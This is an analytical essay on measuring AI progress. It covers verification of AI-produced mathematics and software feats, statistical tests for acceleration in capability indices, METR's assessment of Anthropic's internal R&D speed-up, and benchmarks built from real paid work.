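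OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of those changes repaired proofs, and at least one only updated a citation. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read the other 705 carefully in a day.

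Computers have checked more of the work than people have. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, that makes about 156, or 3.9% of the problems posed. A Lean proof is strong evidence if the formal statement correctly expresses the problem, but the lack of one doesn't mean that the original proof is wrong. The original argument against the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

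Experts have been slower. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Part of the difficulty is the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result, and its reply described the proof as a serious hallucination. That reply doesn't settle whether the proof is correct, since nobody knows how often the model is right about such things.

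For now, I'd count the results with Lean proofs as accomplishments and the rest as claims. That still leaves an extraordinary number. Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician, called the day of the release the start of "a new era" for mathematics, and even the smaller total justifies some of his excitement.

### A literature search, an enzyme and a port

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom's website had listed the problems as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", and the researchers admitted their mistake.

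The episode still deserves an entry, but one that credits the system with ten successful literature searches and no new proofs. Two mathematicians, one of them on leave to work at OpenAI, had used ChatGPT to find the lost solutions, along with partial solutions to 11 more problems. This was useful work that people had failed to do, sometimes for years. A list that required a search of earlier work before accepting any solution would have caught the error before anyone announced it.

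A literature search can miss unpublished work. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the discovery may be new to science but still owe a great deal to unpublished work. "Helped discover" could describe anything from a decisive idea to a quick analysis of someone else's data, so to judge Claude's share, a reader would need to see what the researchers gave it and what it added.

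Mathematics has had a similar dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluids that carries a $1 million prize, when OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. They allege that the company had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Until the dispute is settled, an entry should give both accounts in the field for the human share.

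Software is easier to check. AI agents reportedly ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare what they do. But 11 days is only the calendar time. An entry would also need the number of agents working in parallel, the cost of their tokens, and the hours engineers spent on planning and review, because a thousand agents and a team of reviewers could finish a job in 11 days that one agent would never finish.

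A port is also one of the few feats for which it makes sense to estimate human time, because programmers have ported software before. Someone outside the project should make the estimate, preferably before knowing how long the agents took. A port that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain, as METR's reviewers found with AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified. Experience with the new version over the following months would be better evidence of quality than the speed of the port.

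### An early signal, but not a rate

Individual feats are worth following closely because one verified success is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do something, and it may come well before any benchmark shows the change. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the calibre of his 68 by August 2026. He had long criticised the use of his website as a yardstick, since many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with well-known techniques. Yet he calls the solutions to three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. A few months after the first of these solutions, the number of solved problems on his new list had reached 17.

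Companies also try unreleased models on open problems and can spend as much as they like, while Epoch's benchmark run gave every model the same fixed budget. Feats are therefore the better source on whether something is possible yet.

Lists of accomplishments can't show how often AI succeeds, and even rapid growth in a list isn't enough to establish a trend. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems people give it. If they try 100 problems in one month and 1,000 in the next, the list grows by one entry and then by ten, although the model hasn't changed. More users, larger budgets and more press interest would all have the same effect. The number of Erdős problems that AI has helped to solve probably reflects all of these as well as better models, and no one can tell from the list alone how much each contributed.

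The remedy is to choose the problems before anyone tries them. The organisers would publish the full set, fix the budget and the amount of human help, and report every outcome. An independent checker would confirm each solution and search for earlier work. First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, came close in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten. OpenAI claimed six likely solutions but later withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Because the set was fixed, readers could see the score fall from 60% to 50%. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had 30 referees judge the proofs without knowing who had written them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed.

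The organisers also have to decide what counts as one problem. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, it settled nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants, and that the agent had clearly solved only four of the seven.

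To measure a trend, testers would have to give each new model the same problems under the same conditions. Solutions will gradually enter training data, so Epoch plans to drop problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems will tend to be harder, so a later model's 3% on them could reflect much more ability than Astra's 3% on the full set. Anyone plotting both scores on one chart should first recalculate the older score using only the remaining problems.

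OpenAI could do much of this with material it already has. Sutherland has asked it to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. With that list, others could judge how hard the problems were, try them with their own models, and see whether the next generation of models did better. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Those details would fill most of the remaining fields.

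No rule can require people to list in advance an accomplishment that nobody foresaw. Unexpected results belong in a separate table, each with its date, its cost and the name of whoever checked it. Readers shouldn't calculate a percentage from that table.

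## Estimating the rate of progress and testing for acceleration

Unlike a list of accomplishments, a series of scores on one scale can give a rate of progress. The usual method is to plot the best scores against release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope is the rate. If the scores after some date follow a steeper line than those before it, progress has accelerated. The analyst's choices along the way can change the answer a great deal.

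### Fitting a line and testing for a break

The series has to cover the whole period without saturating, which rules out most single benchmarks. The two main public options are the ECI and METR's time horizons. Time horizons need converting to logarithms first, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line only on a logarithmic scale.

Most analysts then keep only the models that beat everything released before them, so that the many small, cheap models don't lower the trend line. It is sometimes unclear whether a model set a record. Epoch AI's November estimates, for example, give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which came out less than three weeks later.

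To test for a break, the analyst fits a line that can bend at a date τ:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time, b is the slope before the break and b + c is the slope after it, so the ratio (b + c)/b measures the acceleration. Some analysts fit two separate lines instead, which also allows for a sudden jump at the break.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more quantities to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) includes a penalty for this:

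BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

In this formula, n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted quantities. The version with the lower BIC is preferable. Repeating the comparison with other start dates, and then leaving out each model in turn, is worthwhile because a real change of pace shouldn't vanish when one model is removed.

### A worked example

These slopes come from least-squares lines through the record-setting models in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the ECI.

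| Models in the fit | Period | Number | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | March 2023 – June 2026 | 18 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 – June 2024 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February – June 2024 | 4 | 11.5 |
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | September 2024 – June 2026 | 13 | 14.2 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 – August 2025 | 5 | 11.4 |
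| GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | October 2025 – June 2026 | 7 | 18.3 |

The evidence for a break in the trend is strong. Fitting one line to the five models up to June 2024 and another to the 13 later ones, instead of a single line to all 18, cuts the sum of squared errors from 167 to 19. It also lowers the BIC from 46 to 16, even if the break date counts as a fitted quantity. The single line misses GPT-4 by nine points, but it rises almost as fast as the line for the period since September 2024, so comparing those two slopes would not reveal the break.

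The size of the change is much less certain. For almost 13 months no model in the table beat GPT-4 by more than half a point. Because of that plateau, the early slope is only 2.3 points a year, and without GPT-4 it would be 11.5. Epoch's comparison between reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and other models has the same weakness. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, but the 6 becomes almost 11 if GPT-4 is left out. GPT-4's score isn't an error and the plateau was real, but a claim that progress more than doubled depends heavily on this one model.

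The last row exaggerates the apparent further acceleration because it starts from GPT-5 Pro, which is further below the longer trend than any other model in the series. Starting from GPT-5, two months earlier, gives 16.7 points a year.

Mixing editions of the index can distort the estimated rate of progress as much as choosing a bad start date. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's earlier edition and 153.3 in September's. GPT-5.4, released 84 days after GPT-5.2, scored 156.5 in the September edition. Using September scores for both models gives a gain of 13.8 points a year, while using GPT-5.2's earlier score gives 19.4, about 40% more. Mixing editions can also lower the estimate. Between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the gain is 18.7 points a year with September scores but 15.6 with Gemini's earlier score. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two models that fix the scale, which would require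 recalculating every slope in the table.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

To estimate the earlier rate, Epoch extended the index back to December 2021, though it advises caution about values from before 2023. Seven models in that edition set records up to April 2024, four of them before GPT-4. A line through all seven rises 8.2 points a year, which agrees with Epoch's estimate, but a line through the last three rises only 1.1. The 90% estimate is therefore closer to cautious than exaggerated, but it depends on the least reliable scores in the index.

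*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a single rate of progress for the whole frontier. The rate is 0.55 of the paper's units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the ECI scale (range 11 to 16). The paper tests for acceleration by looking for one break, but notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more thoroughly, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

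A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only the main numbered releases from three companies, and another filled in daily values between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

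Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. The best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On that test a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have been training models for. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Two of them also overlap, since benchmarks such as FrontierMath count toward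 both the ECI and the mathematics index. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

The timing of the change does not perfectly fit the most popular explanation for it, the arrival of reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, dates the start of the faster trend in METR's data to February or March 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, came out that September, when several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. The ECI values give the post some support. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the scores of record-setting models without reasoning rose by almost 11 points a year.

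Reasoning may still be the main cause of what came later. Break dates estimated from so few models are imprecise: the post's date and Epoch's October differ, though both come from METR's horizons. Epoch AI also notes that several changes happened within a few months of each other. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers let them use more computing per answer and trained them more with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. A trend line can't separate the effects of these changes. It seems most likely that progress picked up in early 2024 as rivals caught up with GPT-4, and that reasoning models then added a jump and kept the pace high.

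How long the faster rate should last depends on its cause. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. Progress at the frontier hadn't slowed by November 2026.

### What the latest models add

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch AI describes the new score as higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. The line from the worked example, extended to Fable 5.2's release date, reaches 168, about six points below the model's score, and would not reach 174 until about five months later. The 13 models used to fit that line were a little over one point away from it on average, and none was more than 2.2 points away.

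The six-point gap is between a November score and a September line, and similar mixing distorted the GPT-5.2 example. Here, the change of method between those dates is too small to explain the gap. Epoch reports that its November change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and that no frontier model's score changed notably. Astra's 169 is also above the line, by almost four points.

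Epoch does not claim that progress has accelerated again. It mentions the current discussion about AI's contribution to AI research, which could speed up progress, but calls Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". This is sensible for now, because a company can produce one unusually strong model by spending more on it, and a new model's score is least reliable in its first weeks. Several more record scores above the old trend line would be better evidence of a lasting change.

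### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest claim of a recent acceleration is based on one company's internal data. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of how Anthropic uses the index, the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It includes Epoch's public data, but few results link the two datasets, so its values aren't comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic uses a two-piece line like the one above to look for acceleration.

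Since October 2025 this index has risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in fitting the index. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's interpretation that Anthropic "has made roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Based on all its evidence, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

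Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Almost every version gave a figure of about two. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke caused by one odd benchmark, but all the versions involve the same company and mostly the same private tests.

METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It thinks other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

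The public evidence for AI's share of the acceleration is mostly circumstantial. The acceleration began at about the time Claude could first write code on its own for hours, and researchers told METR that they could now test many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. Even if the estimate is accurate, the overall effect could be much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast.

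METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its understanding changed several times as more information came in.

### With and without the unreleased models

Three models that Anthropic hadn't released at the time of the assessment are important to the result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its Claude Haiku 5.5 documentation. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer internal models, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Leaving out every unreleased model matters more. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single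 jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

The public ECI gives a rough way to test that reading. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a period close to METR's baseline, record-setting Claude models rose by 13.2 points a year in Epoch's September table. The later rate depends on where the series ends:

| Claude models after October 2025 | ECI points per year | Compared with the earlier rate |
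|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 | 14.3 | 1.1 times |
| The same, plus Fable 5 | 18.5 | 1.4 times |
| The same, plus Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 | 24.5 | 1.9 times |

Up to the end of May 2026, the public record showed hardly any acceleration. Two models account for nearly all the acceleration that has appeared since. The last row is only approximate, because it adds a November score to September ones and skips the Claude models that came out between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Even so, public scores now produce the same ratio that METR got from private ones. Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR's report and may be one of the three unreleased models, though the codenames aren't enough to confirm this.

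The philosopher Toby Ord reads METR's line differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he found progress only about 1.4 times as fast. His objection is serious because fitting a line that can bend but not jump makes a jump look like a steeper slope. Rodriguez reports AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part Anthropic didn't redact. Shlegeris may be right, but readers can't check the redacted parts.

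The baseline could also make the acceleration look larger than it was, because METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR adds that its index may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than when they are compared with its own earlier ones. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up or had tuned its models less closely to the tests.

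About a fifth of the rise in Claude's best public score between September 2025 and June 2026 came from catching up with rivals. Claude's best score rose by 15.6 points, while the overall frontier rose by 12.5. In September 2025 Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and says he was convinced by it.

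### Which models count, and at what price

Public trends leave out models that companies have not released. If a company always releases its models six months after training them, the public trend line is six months late but has the right slope. If the delay grows, the line rises more slowly than the technology, and if the delay shrinks, it rises faster. Models also need to be dated consistently, because plotting public models by release and internal ones by the end of training would put the internal ones a few months early. At 14 points a year, a three-month error equals 3.5 points, more than half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

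A change in the mix of companies can also make the overall trend accelerate when no single company has. Todd (2026) gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. Capability records can behave in a similar way when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one, so it's worth plotting each company separately as well as the frontier.

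The estimated rate of progress also depends on whether price is held fixed. The ECI uses each model's best result at any setting, so it measures progress regardless of cost. Suppose the best model scores 150 at $10 per task, and the best model at $1 per task scores 140. A year later, the best model scores 164 at $100 per task, and the best at $1 scores 150. Progress was 14 points at any price and 10 points at a fixed price of $1. Both figures are correct, but someone whose budget is still $1 per task gets only the 10-point gain.

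Gundlach and colleagues argued for price-adjusted measures in November 2025, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, and that the fall varied between tasks. The two figures measure different things, because a model that reasons at length may have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. Price per task is therefore the safer basis for a trend.

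Small models give a rough view of progress among cheaper models. In Epoch's September table, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, scored 126.9, and GPT-5.4 Nano, from March 2026, scored 146.3. That is a rise of just under 12 points a year, compared with about 17 at the frontier over almost the same period. GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the score that o3, then a leading model, had reached 11 months earlier. The comparison doesn't hold price fixed, because the models' prices differ and the newer one can use more tokens on reasoning. But it suggests that some of the rise at the frontier came from larger and more expensive models.

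Prices fall partly because computing gets cheaper and companies compete, so an analyst who wants to know how fast AI methods are improving would have to remove those effects first.

### What outsiders can check

| Claim | Evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier rose faster after 2024 than before | Epoch's published scores | Yes, but the size of the change depends on a few early models |
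| Claude models have improved faster since October 2025 | Epoch's published scores | Partly, since two models account for most of it |
| Anthropic's own index is rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate | Internal benchmarks and unreleased models | No |
| AI causes about 80% of that acceleration | Mostly redacted | No |
| OpenAI's agents succeed at research tasks about twice as often as in March 2026 | OpenAI's internal measurements | No |

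METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say how much access it had and which findings depended on the missing material. It has acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a plausible reason to hide the methods, but less obviously every number. A company might benefit from a report of rapid progress if it is about to sell shares, or prefer a lower figure if it has promised tighter safeguards above a certain speed.

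METR's independence makes its account more credible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, its host, saying that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". But Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data, and Globaia notes that it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. METR is a credible witness for the 1.9 figure, but readers don't have the data behind it, and the 80% figure is only METR's best guess.

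Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic believed it hadn't reached that point. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it now has, based partly on what it expects from its next models. A legal filing is stronger evidence than a blog post, but it gives outsiders no additional scores to examine.

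OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. These gains may be real, but the tasks are internal, and the gains don't show how much faster the company's models are improving.

Future releases will allow a better test of the Anthropic claim. Starting from Fable 5.2's score of 174, Claude models would reach about 187 in November 2027 at their earlier rate of 13 points a year, or about 199 at 1.9 times that rate. The 12-point gap is several times the usual scatter around the trend, so Epoch's scores should be enough to tell which projection is closer.

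## Comparing the record with real work

Employers can't use a steady rise in benchmark scores to predict how much more work AI will get done. Most tests leave out features that make ordinary jobs hard, and a company may gain little even from a model that does each task well.

### Why a score may not carry over

Requests at work are often vague. A manager who asks for "a short note on the Leeds contract" expects the employee to know who will read it and what the client disliked last time. A test has to include such facts in the prompt, or nobody could mark the answer fairly. Lee adds that it sometimes isn't clear what needs doing at work, and that goals can change halfway through a project.

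Most jobs also involve other people. A model might draft a budget in ten minutes, but somebody still has to get the sales figures from a colleague and persuade two departments to accept cuts. METR's researchers concede, in a passage Witkin quotes, that coordinating or competing with others probably makes tasks harder.

Mistakes do more harm at work than in a test, where a wrong answer usually scores zero. Suppose a model saves a firm $500 when its work is correct and costs it $2,000 when it makes an unnoticed error. The firm breaks even if the model is right 80% of the time. At 50%, the firm loses an average of $750 per task.

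Much work is also hard to grade. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried scoring freelance projects with a checklist for each one. Some work, especially design, could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they had people judge each project as a whole.

### Tests built on paid work

Several groups have tried to build tests that are closer to real jobs. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly computer-based occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The model gets a request and reference files, and must produce a finished document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other file.

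On 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Because this figure includes ties, a model equal to the professional would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%.

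Taste and presentation affect the result. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was, since a narrow loss counts the same as an unusable file.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the GDPval scores of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 had risen in a roughly straight line. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* lists GDPval among measures increasing "at a better than exponential rate", but GDPval's win rate can't do that for long, because it can't pass 100%.

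The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on whole projects. Its creators, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought most of these projects, already completed, from freelancers in fields such as game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each model gets the original brief and files. Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

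In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the index's 240 projects. By November 2026 Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3%. All but ten of the projects are private, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, which is some of the best evidence that AI's gains extend to paid work. However, a model that completes 41% of the projects might earn much less than 41% of the money. The average price was $633 but the median was only $200, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total. The index also leaves out jobs that require discussion with the client.

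*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers many more occupations. The MIT project behind it has collected over 20,000 examples of tasks and tested more than 40 models, but the results so far come from about 17,000 ratings on some 3,000 tasks. The tasks come from a US government list of what people do in each job. People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 means the answer is just good enough for a manager to accept without edits.

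Success fell only gently as tasks got longer:

log-odds of success = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀ T

Here T is the time the task takes a person. If the success rate is 60%, making the task ten times as long lowers it to about 52%. In roughly three-quarters of the job groups, the researchers couldn't detect any effect of length. When they refitted METR's 2025 data, they got a slope of about 1.08, more than three times as steep as their own. They think the most likely reason is that METR's software tasks have definite answers, while theirs cover a wide mix of work with no single right answer.

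Time horizons are a poor summary of these results because the slope is so shallow that a small change in success rate produces a large change in horizon. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, which is similar to METR's faster estimates but only weak confirmation of them. On the Mertens curve, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 58% multiplies the 50% horizon by ten. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the same tenfold gain requires a rise from 50% to 88%. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates, which rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

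The pass mark matters a great deal for the same reason. The best models of spring 2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours when the standard was "minimally sufficient", but nine minutes when it was "average quality", one step up the scale.

The success rates are probably higher than the models would achieve across these jobs as a whole. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick tasks that AI might shorten by at least 10%, and put all the necessary information in the prompt. They project success rates of 80–95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, but call this an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at the recent pace.

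### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Human time per task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | An expert rates the work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% for the best model (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours on average | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% for the best agent (October 2025), 41.3% for Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
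| MIT study | Mostly 20 minutes to 10 hours | A manager would accept it without edits as minimally sufficient | About 65% on tasks of 3–4 hours (third quarter of 2025) |

In autumn 2025, someone could have cited these tests to show either that AI did most office work acceptably or that it could do almost no freelance work. The difference in task length explains only part of this gap. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, going from seven hours to 28.9 would lower a success rate of 47.6% to about 21%. With the shallower MIT slope, the rate would fall to about 43%. Both estimates are far above the 2.5% measured on freelance work.

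The kind of work probably explains more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, while their own index has more design, audio and video.

Whole projects are also harder to complete because one missing or broken part can make the rest useless. If each project had ten independent parts, a model that got each part right 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that got each part right 92% of the time would complete about 43%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how the index could rise from almost nothing to 41% in 13 months without an equally large improvement in the quality of each part.

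The three results are therefore compatible. GDPval is more useful to a firm that wants to help its accountants with individual tasks, and the Remote Labor Index is more useful to one that wants to replace its freelance designers.

### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

Researchers chose the tasks in all three tests, but OpenAI and Google have also published figures on the tasks their own staff give to AI agents. In November 2026, Naam used those figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong.

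He puts the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on ECI scores, which assume that every five points double the horizon, are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. Google published figures for only one period, so his claim about growth depends on OpenAI's figures alone.

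OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows the results of fitting METR's formula to each month's rates, with the two groups of tasks treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
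| 50% horizon (fitted) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon (fitted) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely changes, as Naam says, and ends at 16 minutes. Naam reached the same figure by starting from fuller data and adjusting it upward to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. But the 50% horizon doubles in about five months, close to METR's recent rates. The 50% horizon is also the safer estimate, because 16 minutes is far outside the range of tasks used for the fit.

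Horizons on real tasks still grew more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts, at both the 50% and 80% success rates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that pace, horizons would grow 3.8-fold in seven months under the five-point rule. The fitted 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the fitted 80% horizon 1.3-fold. So Naam is right that real tasks lag, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

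The 33-fold gap in level may arise partly because the estimates measure different people's time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know its code, that difference alone could reduce the unexplained gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times faster, but replies that the gap is larger than that.

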